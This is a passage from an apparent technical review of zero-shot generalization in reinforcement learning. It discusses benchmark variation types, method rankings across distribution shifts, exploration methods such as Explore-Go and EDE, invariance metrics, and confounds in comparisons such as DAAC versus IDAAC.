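| Observation | 29 | 53% | 10 |
| Reward | 20 | 36% | 0 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 35% | 1 |

These totals come from the text of the journal version. The rows of its table instead add up to 43 for state and 21 for reward, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. RWRL, a suite of simulated control tasks, is the one environment that varies only the dynamics.

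Every environment in the survey's table that varies the reward also varies the state. Unless the researcher keeps the layout fixed, an agent that fails at a new goal may have failed because the layout was also new. According to Kirk and colleagues, only CausalWorld makes it easy to test all four kinds of variation at once. CARL covers all four across its collection of environments, but no single environment in it does.

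The count covers what environments allowed when the journal published the survey in January 2023, before Kinetix and ARC-AGI-3 existed. It doesn't measure how often researchers use each kind of variation to separate training from testing.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) made a more recent but narrower comparison in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They classified a selection of studies by the part of the interaction that changed, and found none that changed the observation mechanism. They define this mechanism as the way a given state becomes an observation, for example through a camera's resolution or noise. The survey, which lists 29 environments with observation variation, uses a different definition. Wibowo and colleagues count the arrangement of the scene as part of the starting state, so a repainted wall could fall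 under "state" in their scheme and "observation" in the survey's.

They also add a category that the survey lacks, which covers changes in how a computer runs the policy. For example, storing a trained network's weights at lower numerical precision can change the actions it selects, even in the same environment.

### Whether the best method stays the best

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether robustness to visual changes is a single ability, so that the method that copes best with one kind of change usually copes best with the others. It puts eight algorithms into a common codebase, trains agents in one fixed environment per task, and tests them without further training in altered environments, using five random seeds per task.

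| Simulated task | Change in testing | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | colours, background, lighting | PIE-G |
| Robot hand | large change of camera | SGQN |
| Driving | weather, lighting | SRM |
| Driving | tunnels, roundabouts, narrow roads | none did well |
| Indoor navigation | appearance, lighting | PIE-G |
| Robot arm | colours, lighting | PIE-G, by a little |
| Robot arm | different make of arm | none did well |

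PIE-G uses an image encoder already trained on a large collection of photographs. SGQN trains the agent to rely on the pixels that matter most to its decisions, and SRM randomly removes some of the coarse or fine detail from training images.

The two robot-hand rows are the best evidence because the simulator and the tasks stay the same. PIE-G led when colours and lighting changed, but under a large camera change nearly every method except SGQN stopped working. Comparing PIE-G on the robot hand with SRM in driving is less informative because the task changed along with the shift. Yuan and colleagues suggest that SGQN does well because it has learned the shape and position of the objects that matter. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

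The driving test with new roads is also hard to interpret. According to the main text, testing took place in heavy rain at sunset, which counts as an unfamiliar condition in the weather test, but according to the appendix, the weather was the same as in training. If the rain was new, the roads may not be the only cause of the poor scores.

An older algorithm, DrQ, generalized somewhat to new weather in the driving task. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it produced much the same actions whatever image it received. If so, its score is a poor measure of how well it handles changes in the image.

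Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, made a similar comparison for a wider range of shifts, mostly non-visual. They trained each algorithm by its own procedure, froze the policies, and tested them on a common set of disturbances. They used five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. Among the algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment, two shared first place across four kinds of shift:

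- DR-SAC, which trains SAC under randomly varied physics, did best with changed physics and with delayed actions.
- ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains PPO against an adversary that corrupts its observations, did best with disturbed observations and with disturbed actions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the shift a method claims to address does not reliably predict where it will do best. Their two winners support only a weaker version of this claim, since each led on the shift it was designed for and also on one it was not. The physics result may partly reflect the fact that DR-SAC had trained on varied physics and most of its competitors had not. Among methods that learn from a fixed dataset, the leader changed from one shift to another.

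In both studies the ranking changed within a single category of the survey. New colours and a moved camera are both observation variation. Changed gravity, delayed actions and disturbed actions all alter the effect of the agent's chosen action, so they are dynamics variation. A claim that a method is "robust to dynamics variation" is therefore too broad if the evidence comes only from changes in gravity.

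Wibowo and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend that researchers who claim robustness always name the components that changed in testing. Their evidence partly overlaps with the studies above because they reuse results from Yuan and colleagues. They add the Robust-Gymnasium benchmark and their own experiments in a small grid world, where the ranking of DQN, A2C and PPO also depended on what changed. In those experiments, the change happened while the agent was interacting with the environment, and the scores included its recovery afterwards, so the scores measure adaptation as well as immediate robustness.

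Success on one shift can still help predict success on another, even when the best method changes. On average, the robust methods tested by Chen and colleagues outscored standard ones at all four levels of severity, although their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. But a method that learns the original task better also starts from a higher score under every shift, so measuring how far robustness itself carries over would require comparing how much of its original score each method keeps under each shift, across many methods. The published rankings show only that the best method for one shift is often not the best for another.

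Some of the changes in ranking could also be chance. If two methods are equally good and a researcher compares them on ten independent test sets, each will lead at least once with probability

1 − 2 × (1/2)^10 ≈ 0.998.

A small lead that shifts from one method to another is therefore weak evidence. The robot-hand result is more convincing because most methods stopped working entirely when the camera moved.

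### Several test sets instead of one score

Kirk and colleagues propose scoring each method on several test sets, each for a different type of generalization. They suggest starting by dividing the sets by what varies and by whether the test requires interpolation or extrapolation. A single average can hide differences between these scores, as an invented example shows.

| Method | Training context | New backgrounds | Moved camera | Average of the two tests |
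|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 720 | 360 | 540 |
| B | 700 | 490 | 420 | 455 |

Method A has the higher average, but method B is the better choice if the camera may get knocked out of place. When the camera moves, method B keeps 60% of its original score, compared with 40% for method A.

The survey recommends showing such results in a radar plot, which puts each test set on its own spoke and joins the scores into a polygon. A plain table is safer because the polygon's area depends on the order of the spokes.

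Adding only test sets takes little extra computing time because one trained policy can run on all of them. Ten test sets of 20 episodes each, at 1,000 steps per episode, take 200,000 steps, which is less than 1% of the 25 million steps used to train an agent in Procgen's easy mode.

Kirk and colleagues also recommend measuring context efficiency, which takes much more compute because each number of training contexts requires training new agents. Ten runs on every Procgen game in easy mode take 480 GPU-hours, so doing this for five training set sizes takes 2,400.

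Most of the effort in adding test sets goes into designing them. Few environments let researchers set the necessary factors, and even in those, they have to choose which changes to test and how large to make them. Chen and colleagues specify each disturbance by where it enters, what it alters, how it is generated, how strong it is, and how it changes during an episode. Their full evaluation has 273 such configurations.

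Strength is especially hard to match between different shifts. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the image by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its original level. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Equal pixel changes are therefore not equally difficult, and a lower score for blur than for brightness may reflect the chosen strengths. One remedy is to base the strengths on the intended use, as Chen and colleagues did when they measured each factor on the real robot and marked that value on their performance curves.

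Testing each shift separately can also miss the effect of several shifts at once. When Chen and colleagues combined the shifts in a walking task and a pushing task, the strongest method of each type fell below half its original score, lower than under any single shift. In the Distracting Control Suite, combined distractions hurt performance more than the separate results would predict. A useful set of tests therefore includes at least one realistic combination, along with the single shifts that help explain a failure.

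Results other than return may also matter. In a drawer task, Chen and colleagues found that two methods both reached 99.6% on task performance, but one stayed within its safety limit on joint movement in 84% of episodes and the other never did.

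## Test-score gains from more varied data and larger networks

A method can raise the test score on any of these benchmarks without teaching the agent to ignore irrelevant features. The agent may have trained on more varied data, or its network may learn better and so improve on training levels as well as new ones. Separating four sources of improvement is useful because each needs a different comparison.

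| Source of the gain | Example | What a fair comparison keeps the same |
|---|---|---|
| More contexts | 2,000 CoinRun levels instead of 500 | total steps, network, algorithm |
| More varied states in the same contexts | the agent visits rooms off its usual route | contexts, total steps, network |
| More varied renderings | one robot pose blended with many photographs | contexts, total steps, network |
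| Better optimization or a larger network | twice as many channels | contexts, total steps and, ideally, the states visited |

The training return helps to distinguish these sources. A larger network or a more stable algorithm tends to raise both training and test returns. Training on more contexts can lower the training return while raising the test return. When Nature-CNN agents trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels instead of 100, they solved a smaller share of their training levels and a larger share of new ones. Strongly altered images can also make training harder, as SAC's results with random colours showed. More varied states may not change the training return, because the agent already solves its training levels.

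Researchers can sometimes generate the extra contexts. Chapman and colleagues did this by calculating how a recorded step would have turned out under slightly different physics. Varied states are easier to get, since the agent only has to behave differently in its existing levels.

### Why more steps need not add variety

An agent that has learned a level takes much the same route through it in every episode, so further training mostly repeats the same states. Weltevrede and colleagues' 2023 study of diverse replay used a small four-room grid with about 40 open squares. The agent can face in four directions, so each arrangement of doorways and goal has about 160 states, and the 40 training contexts have at most about 6,400 in total. In 500,000 steps, an agent could visit each state nearly 80 times, but if it settles early on a 12-step route in each context, it will keep seeing only about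 480 of them. Taking 1% of its actions at random barely helps, because more than nine in ten episodes will still follow the route exactly.

Weltevrede and colleagues kept the contexts, the network and the number of steps fixed and varied only how long the agent explored. Their DQN agents began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to 1%. This decline took the first 50,000 steps in the shortest of five schedules and all 500,000 in the longest. Overall, about 6% of actions were random in the shortest schedule and about half in the longest. DQN learns from a stored set of past steps called a replay buffer, which here was large enough to keep every step.

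The training return, measured without random actions, was largely the same under all five schedules, but the test return rose with the amount of exploration. This was true both when only the agent's starting position and direction were new and when new doorways made the test levels unreachable during training.

In a further experiment, training continued to a million steps, but exploration still faded out by the halfway point. After that, the agent added mostly familiar routes to its buffer, and its test return began to fall. A second agent sampled evenly from the distinct state-action pairs in its buffer, regardless of how often each had occurred. It kept improving and finished ahead on every measure except training return. Extra steps in the same contexts had thus made the first agent's data less varied.

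### Exploration without a neural network

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with agents that have no network. Their agents store a separate value for each action in each square of a 5 × 5 grid. The agent trains from one corner, with the goal four steps away along the edge, and is tested from another corner, eight steps from the same goal. It gets 2 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.04 for every other step, so the best possible return is 1.88 in training and 1.72 in testing.

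One agent explores by acting at random some of the time. The other uses an upper confidence bound (UCB), which means that it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a)).

Q is the estimated value of the action, t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried this action in this square, and c sets the strength of the bonus. An action tried once gets ten times the bonus of an action tried a hundred times, so the agent keeps returning to neglected parts of the grid.

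Both agents trained for 1,000 episodes and quickly reached the best training return. In testing, the UCB agent reliably found the best route, while the randomly exploring agent did much worse and varied more from run to run. Jiang and colleagues chose each agent's exploration setting by its test return, so the weaker result is not due to a poorly chosen setting.

Nothing learned about one state in such a table carries over to another. The UCB agent succeeded because it had already practised in the states it needed at test time. This practice is useful, but it does not explain the improvement with new doorways, where every test state was new.

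Weltevrede and colleagues traced that improvement to the network's internal representation. They took trained networks, froze the image layers and the layer after them, and trained a new output layer on narrow data consisting only of steps from near-optimal training routes. The networks that had originally seen more varied data still did better on new levels. Freezing only the image layers did not preserve the advantage.

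### How irrelevant states act like data augmentation

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is at the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts in a different arm. This table shows one such arrangement, with the best action in each state on a shortest route.

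| Background | Top arm | Right arm | Bottom arm | Left arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | down | | | |
| Green | | left | | |
| Red | | | up | |
| Magenta | | | | right |

An agent that visits only the filled cells can choose correctly from the background colour alone, moving down on blue and left on green. That rule doesn't help on a white background. The best route through the training levels never passes through the empty cells, but the agent can reach them by moving from the end of one arm to the next. Once it has practised in all 16 cells, the correct action can be predicted from position but no longer from colour.

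The new states therefore work like data augmentation. The blue level with the agent on the right arm looks like a recoloured copy of the green level's starting position, and the best action is the same in both. The agent can learn from the rewards that colour doesn't matter, whereas a researcher who recolours images has to know this in advance.

PPO solved all four training levels but did not reliably reach the goal on white. With added exploration, it learned more slowly, ended with a similar training return and did significantly better on white.

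Exploration can break only those correlations that the agent's own actions can change, which excludes the fixed position of the coin in CoinRun.

### The cost in value accuracy

Visiting unusual states can also lead the agent to learn wrong values. DQN adjusts the value of an action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, which the network itself estimates. Suppose a random, unrewarded step leads into a side room from which the best continuation is worth 0.8, but the agent has hardly practised there and estimates 0.2. With a discount of 0.9, the network learns a value of 0.18 for the step when the correct value is 0.72. The error will persist until the agent has practised the rest of the way to the goal.

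More varied data removes some misleading correlations, but a network trained to fit inaccurate values may learn new ones, such as an association between a certain arrangement of doorways and a low value.

The 2026 paper measured both effects in the four rooms, where the correct value of every state can be calculated. Adding a small share of random steps to DQN's buffer barely changed the training return and slightly raised the test return. It also increased the average error in the estimated values, but here the benefit of variety slightly outweighed that harm.

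### Explore-Go

The paper's own method, Explore-Go, aims for varied training data and accurate value estimates. Each training episode begins with a phase in which the agent explores and ignores the reward. This phase lasts a random number of steps, up to 50 in the four rooms, where an episode lasts at most 100. The agent then starts an ordinary episode from wherever it ended up, and learns only from that second part. Because it practises the whole route from an unusual state to the goal, its value estimates along the way become more accurate. In testing, it skips the exploration phase.

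The experiments used 200 training contexts, 200 test contexts with new doorways and goals, and 8 million steps. That total includes exploration steps, so Explore-Go agents learned from fewer steps than ordinary agents. They still had higher test returns with both DQN and PPO. With PPO, Explore-Go lowered the training return, so better learning of the training contexts can't explain the gain on the test contexts. The PPO comparison does not control for the amount of computation, because Explore-Go also has to train a second agent to explore.

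More exploration alone did not have the same effect. Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with two other ways of making DQN explore:

- One gave parallel copies of the agent different exploration strengths, so that some kept exploring throughout training. These agents covered more of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go agents, but had larger value errors and lower test returns.
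- The other made the exploration bonus 50 times stronger. This increased the variety in the buffer without making the values more accurate, and the test return again stayed below Explore-Go's.

When the exploration phase's steps were added to Explore-Go's own buffer, value error rose and test return fell.

These results fit a trade-off between variety and accuracy but, as the paper acknowledges, do not prove it. Explore-Go changes both which states the agent trains on and how accurate its values are. A stricter test would train agents on identical states, once with the correct values and once with deliberately wrong ones. The four rooms are small enough for this test.

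Results on other tasks were mixed. In a first-person maze built on the game *Doom*, Explore-Go raised the test return significantly, while the training return stayed about the same. On two robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it gave at most a slight advantage when agents received joint readings. With camera images, it clearly helped on one of the two tasks, even though the baseline already used random cropping, so more varied states can help even when the images are already varied. The joint-reading and image results are hard to compare because the joint-reading experiment used five training contexts and the image experiment used 30. Most of the tasks also involve reaching a place or a pose, where practice from unusual starting points is especially likely to help.

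*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) trained agents to imitate recorded demonstrations, before or alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Varied demonstrations helped generalization more than near-optimal ones, which show little besides the best route.

### Exploration on Procgen

Jiang and colleagues' method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), guides the agent toward states where its value estimates are uncertain. In a grid, an agent can find rarely visited states by counting its visits to each square, but this doesn't work in Procgen because the agent almost never sees the same image twice.

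Some of that uncertainty is not useful for exploration. Two levels can look alike at some point but lead to different rewards, and more training will not help the agent tell which one it is in. EDE therefore trains several output layers, called heads, on top of a shared network. Each head predicts a range of possible returns rather than one average. If two heads both predict a return of 0 or 10 with equal chance, their matching predictions suggest that the outcome is unpredictable and there is little to learn. If one head predicts 2 and the other 8, at least one is wrong, and more data would help. The average prediction is 5 in both cases, but EDE adds an exploration bonus only in the second. EDE also gives parallel copies of the agent different exploration strengths, a component that the Explore-Go paper later tested separately.

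Jiang and colleagues tested EDE in Procgen's easy mode, with five runs per game. On the test levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it extends, and its interquartile mean was more than twice as high. Removing either the bonus or the varied exploration strengths lowered the score. A related method that rewarded total uncertainty, including uncertainty caused by randomness, did worse than plain DQN.

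All methods used the same number of steps, but EDE takes more compute to run because it has several heads. Jiang and colleagues note that exploration can help by teaching the agent things that matter only in new levels, or by improving its training performance, some of which carries over. The comparison reports test scores without training scores alongside them, so it doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

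Their results on Crafter, another benchmark with generated levels, suggest that the second way matters. Every Crafter episode has a new level, so the agent has no small training set to overfit. Replacing only Rainbow's exploration method raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7% after a million steps. That gain must come from learning faster across many levels, and some of the Procgen gain may come from this too.

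### Network design and optimization

Changing the network doesn't directly add levels, states or images, but the CoinRun and Procgen studies found that larger networks score higher on new levels. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2022) later changed the geometry of the network's internal representation instead of its size.

Cetin and colleagues start from the tree of possible futures, which grows exponentially. If every situation has three possible continuations, there are 3 futures after one step and 59,049 after ten. Flat space can't represent such a tree accurately in a few dimensions because its volume grows too slowly with radius. A disc with ten times the radius, for example, has only a hundred times the area. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with radius, as the number of futures does with each step. The researchers therefore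 expected hyperbolic representations to favour features that affect what happens next over fixed ones such as the background colour.

They first measured how tree-like the representations of ordinary PPO agents were, on a scale from 0 for a perfect tree to 1. In all four Procgen games they examined, the value soon fell to between 0.22 and 0.28. In FruitBot and StarPilot, it kept falling, and the generalization gap stayed small. In BigFish and Dodgeball, it rose again, while the test return stalled and the gap kept growing. Those two games are another case where more training on the same 200 levels helped only on those levels. Four games are too few to show that the loss of tree structure caused the overfitting.

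Simply switching the last part of the network to hyperbolic space made PPO considerably worse because its updates became far too large and erratic. Cetin and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the representation and limiting how strongly each layer can amplify its input. They report that the stabilized version improved performance and generalization on almost all Procgen games. Stabilization can also affect generalization, so the gains can be credited to the geometry only after a comparison with an ordinary network stabilized in the same way.

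Better optimization can also raise test scores. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes a feedback loop in DQN-like algorithms. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its value estimate for that action in both the current state and the next, which looks similar. The next state's higher estimate then enters the following update and raises the current state's estimate again. In an idealized case, the estimate climbs towards r / (1 − γ), where r is the reward and γ the discount. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 could push the estimate towards 100. The paper also notes that small errors in the estimates can change which action the agent picks, and therefore which states it visits.

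When agents collect their own data, a better algorithm or network produces a different policy, which visits different states. This makes it hard to tell whether a higher test score comes from better optimization or more varied states. A researcher can remove the difference in data by training both networks on the same recorded steps, or measure it by logging how many distinct states each agent visits.

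Rankings on Procgen also depend on the summary statistic. EDE clearly beat IDAAC, an extension of PPO that had previously led on Procgen, by median and interquartile mean, but the two had about the same mean score. The 2026 Q-learning paper describes its Procgen results as competitive. Scores from the 2020 competition cannot be compared with EDE's because the competition used four extra games and much shorter training.

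## Whether agents learn invariance: definitions, tests and evidence

A higher test score may mean that an agent has learned to ignore irrelevant features, but the score can't prove it. To test this directly, researchers keep the underlying state fixed, change one factor that doesn't affect the best action, and measure how much the agent's action probabilities change. For example, they can pause a game, swap the background, and compare the probabilities before and after.

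Let o and o′ be two images of the same state s. The agent's sensitivity in that state is

d(s) = D(π(·|o), π(·|o′)),

where D is a distance between probability distributions. A simple choice is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose an agent would go left, go right or jump with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a blue background, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on a green one. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. An agent is invariant to the background if d(s) is zero in every state it can reach, for every pair of backgrounds.

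To compare several agents, the researcher must test them all on the same recorded states. Otherwise, an agent that dies early is tested only on the start of each level. If an agent has memory, the researcher must redraw the whole episode up to the tested state, because earlier images also affect its choice of action.

### How sensitivity relates to return

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, connect this measure to the generalization gap. For a given rendering ξ, such as one background, they define the induced state policy

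π_ξ(a|s) = Σ π(a|o) · P_ξ(o|s), summed over the possible images o.

The induced policy π_ξ gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s after the renderer has drawn that state. They prove that a memoryless agent's return under rendering ξ equals the return of π_ξ in the underlying MDP. When only the rendering changes, the whole generalization gap is therefore the difference in return between two induced policies in the same MDP.

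Small distances between the policies guarantee a small gap in expected return. If the distance is at most ε in every state and an episode lasts H steps, the two policies can be run so that they ever choose different actions with probability at most Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the expected returns differ by at most a tenth of the range of possible returns. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related bound using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. Such a guarantee requires the largest distance over all states to be small, because an average distance of 0.01 could come from a single state in a hundred, where the new background makes the agent step off a ledge.

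The converse of the guarantee is false, because an agent can get a high test score and still be strongly sensitive to the background. Suppose a pillar blocks the path and the routes around it are equally long. An agent that goes left on blue backgrounds and right on green ones has a distance of 1 at the pillar but gets the full return on both.

Invariance doesn't guarantee a high score either. An agent that always moves right has a distance of zero, as does one that picks every action at random. Reports of sensitivity should therefore also give the return, and ideally the result of a second test that changes something relevant. Hilton and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Understanding RL Vision* by making the saws in CoinRun invisible. The share of levels in which their agent died on a saw rose from 0.37% to 32.2%, so its behaviour depended on seeing them. The agents that ran past the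 moved coin were too invariant, since they largely ignored a position that mattered.

Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on the task. If a motor's direction is reversed between contexts, the best action reverses too, so an agent that acted the same way in both would be wrong in one of them.

### Swapping backgrounds in Procgen

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind on three Procgen games. They recorded 1,000 images from 20 training levels and made ten more versions of each image with different backgrounds. For PPO, PPG and two methods of their own, they then measured how much the action probabilities changed with the background, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

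They found no significant difference between the methods in how much the action probabilities changed when the background changed, although their own methods scored much higher on new levels over the full suite. The features in the last layer before the action probabilities did change less in their methods.

Raileanu and Fergus call the comparison of policies inconclusive because several Procgen actions do the same thing. If an agent assigns probability 0.9 to one rightward action when the background is black and 0.9 to another rightward action when it is blue, the total variation distance is at least 0.8, even though the character usually moves right in both cases. A better test would first add up the probabilities of equivalent actions, as Keshari did for entropy in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*. The feature comparison is also inconclusive because it depends on scale.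 Halving every feature and doubling the weights applied to them leaves the policy unchanged but halves the measured distance.

### Changing one visual factor at a time

*KAGE-Bench* applies the one-factor approach to both training and testing. Cherepanov and colleagues built a two-dimensional platform game with 93 adjustable parameters and kept its physics and rewards the same under every visual setting. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings in six groups. The two settings in each pair differ in one visual factor, such as the background, the character's appearance, moving distractors, image filters or lighting.

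The success rate of a standard PPO agent trained with a convolutional network often collapsed when the background, brightness or colour changed, but fell comparatively little when the character's appearance changed. An average over all the pairs would have hidden this difference.

Some changes left the agent running forward but unable to finish the level. In a game that rewards progress, such an agent can keep much of its return while failing every level, so Cherepanov and colleagues also report distance travelled and the share of levels completed.

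The game is fast enough for many such comparisons. Training runs at about 52,000 steps per second on one GPU, so 25 million steps, the budget in Procgen's easy mode, would take eight minutes. Ten runs on each of the 34 pairs would take about 45 GPU-hours. The results so far come from one simple game and a baseline algorithm, and they measure lost performance rather than the distance between action distributions. They show which factor caused a failure, but not how. For example, a new background could have caused it by hiding an obstacle's outline or by looking like an obstacle itself.

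Methods that aim at invariance aren't always tested this way. *Before We Adapt* notes that a 2024 version of the world-model algorithm TD-MPC added a behavioural metric to make its representation more robust, but that no study had directly tested its zero-shot generalization across contexts.

### Varied training as a cause of invariance

More varied data and learned invariance can both explain the same improvement. In Weltevrede and colleagues' cross-shaped grid, for example, colour no longer predicted the best action once the agent visited extra states. The added variety raised the score, probably by making the agent invariant to colour.

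Hilton and colleagues looked for such an effect inside CoinRun networks, using a method that finds groups of units that are active together and shows which parts of the screen activate them. In a network trained on unlimited levels, a middle layer had features for coins, saws, enemies and platform edges. In a network trained on only 100 levels, the features were much harder to interpret. Many responded to irrelevant background objects, and the predicted value rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps were left.

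They then trained two networks at each of seven training-set sizes, and two researchers judged what share of each network's features made sense. The averages below are calculated from the published figures.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable features | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
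| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Hilton and colleagues use these observations to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network will usually develop features people can interpret, such as features for objects, when its training data vary enough in that respect, and not otherwise. CoinRun rearranges objects from level to level, and the interpretable features were for objects. But the game has only a few visual patterns, and the network's early layers seemed to have memorized particular colour combinations.

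They call the hypothesis "highly unproven", with good reason. The ratings were subjective, and the two researchers gave one of the networks trained on 100 levels ratings of 53% and 9%. They could also partly guess the number of levels from the value curves, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. An interpretable feature also isn't necessarily invariant. A unit that reliably responds to saws may respond more strongly on a dark background. In one case the network briefly mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

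The background swap in Procgen gives more direct evidence. Raileanu and Fergus included a plain PPO agent trained on 10,000 levels instead of 200. In some cases its features and value predictions changed less than those of the methods designed for robustness, although PPO's objective has no term for invariance.

### A four-arm comparison

Many methods do ask for it, by adding a penalty to the training objective:

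L = L_RL + λ · D(π(·|o), π(·|o′)).

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too large, a constant policy minimizes the total loss because it makes the penalty zero.

The penalty needs two images of the same state, which must come from a simulator or from image augmentation. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, encourages the same policy on original and perturbed images. An agent trained this way has seen images that a plain baseline has not, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the penalty with the effect of the extra images. The algorithm also receives information about which images show the same state.

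Four groups of agents, which differ in how many backgrounds their renderings draw on and whether the penalty is on, can separate the effects of these two factors. Every group trains on the same 200 levels for the same number of steps, and every update uses two renderings of each state. Groups without the penalty learn from both renderings, with the same action and estimated benefit attached to each. The scores here are invented, and the last column is the average total variation distance on backgrounds that no group trained on.

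| Group | Backgrounds | Penalty | Training score | Test score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | no | 90 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Extra variants | 40 | no | 86 | 68 | 0.15 |
| Invariance loss | 4 | yes | 88 | 58 | 0.25 |
| Both | 40 | yes | 85 | 71 | 0.10 |

The extra backgrounds alone add 18 points and the penalty alone adds 8. Together they add 21 points rather than 26, so their effects overlap by 5. A paper that compared only the first and last rows would report the 21-point gain and might credit all of it to the penalty.

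Because of the overlap, the 21 points can't be divided in a single correct way. The penalty adds 8 points when there are few backgrounds and 3 when there are many. Averaging over the two orders in which a researcher could add the changes gives 5.5 points to the penalty and 15.5 to the backgrounds. Reporting all four scores is more useful, because how much the penalty would help a researcher depends on how many backgrounds they can render.

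The distance column shows that extra backgrounds reduced the distance from 0.40 to 0.15 without any penalty, as we would expect if variety had produced invariance. The training scores fell slightly in every group, so faster learning of the training levels can't explain the gains. But the table doesn't prove that the smaller distance caused the higher scores, because the extra backgrounds could have improved the agent in other ways.

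### Separate value learning and an added loss

Raileanu and Fergus's main experiment is close to this design but lacks one group. It addresses a problem with PPO, which usually uses one network to produce both the policy and an estimate of the value (the discounted reward still to come), even though the two tasks need different information.

Their example uses two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game. The opening scenes are equivalent apart from their colours, and the best action in both is to move right. PPO finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount of 0.999 per step, the opening scenes have values of 10 × 0.999^24 ≈ 9.76 and 10 × 0.999^50 ≈ 9.51. The opening screen doesn't show how long the level is, so a network can predict both values accurately only by recognizing the level, for instance by its background. The policy then shares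 features that encode the background.

Their first method, DAAC, trains a separate network to predict the value. The policy network instead predicts the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. The advantage depends much less on the length of the level than the value does. Their second method, IDAAC, adds an invariance loss. Another small network is trained to predict which of two images from the same episode came first, based on their features, and the policy network is trained to produce features that make this impossible. The loss needs no additional renderings because both images come from ordinary play, but it targets invariance to the time left in the level rather than to the background.

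These are average scores over the 16 Procgen games with 200 training levels and 10 runs, where 100 is PPO's score.

| Method | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

On test levels, IDAAC scores 63.7 points higher than PPO, and DAAC scores 62.3 points higher. The 1.4-point difference between IDAAC and DAAC is well within the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about 6. Raileanu and Fergus say the result shows the benefit of combining both ideas, but this table supports only the first, which DAAC also uses.

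Their scores for individual games suggest a slightly larger benefit from the invariance loss. Expressing each game's mean as a percentage of PPO's and averaging gives 169 for DAAC and 176 for IDAAC, which doesn't match the published averages. Over two fifths of the 7-point difference between the two methods comes from one game, Plunder. With either set of averages, DAAC accounts for at least nine tenths of IDAAC's lead over PPO. The search over settings also suggests that the invariance loss contributes little, since its best weight on Procgen was 0.001, the smallest of the six they tried.

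The comparison does not include PPO with only the invariance loss added. The loss might help more there, because training still pushes PPO's shared network to encode the level. Removing the pressure to recognize levels may already have produced much of the invariance, so the small effect of the loss does not mean that invariance is unimportant. DAAC also scores 31% higher than PPO on the training levels, so part of its gain comes from learning the games better.

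### Uncertainty that remains after training

So far the ideal has been an agent that recognizes the state, whatever it looks like, and takes the best action. An agent trained on a finite number of levels can't always recognize the state, and when it can't, a different kind of policy can do better.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. If it then misreads one in ten maps in new zoos, it would do better there by looking through the windows, even though that was worse in every training zoo.

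They describe the situation as an epistemic POMDP. After training, many environments are still consistent with what the agent has seen. Each test episode works as if someone drew one of these at random, in proportion to its probability given the training data. The hidden part of the state is which environment the agent is in. The environment itself may be fully visible, as in the zoo, where the map contains everything the robot needs. If the agent's prior beliefs are correct, a policy's expected test return equals its return in this POMDP.

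Their clothing-picture task, in which each wrong guess costs a point, makes the consequences easy to calculate. There are ten possible labels, and the agent gets at most 20 attempts per picture. Suppose that for a new picture the agent's training supports "shirt" with probability 0.6, "coat" with 0.3 and "dress" with 0.1. (These probabilities are invented.)

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
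| Always guess "shirt" | −8.0 |
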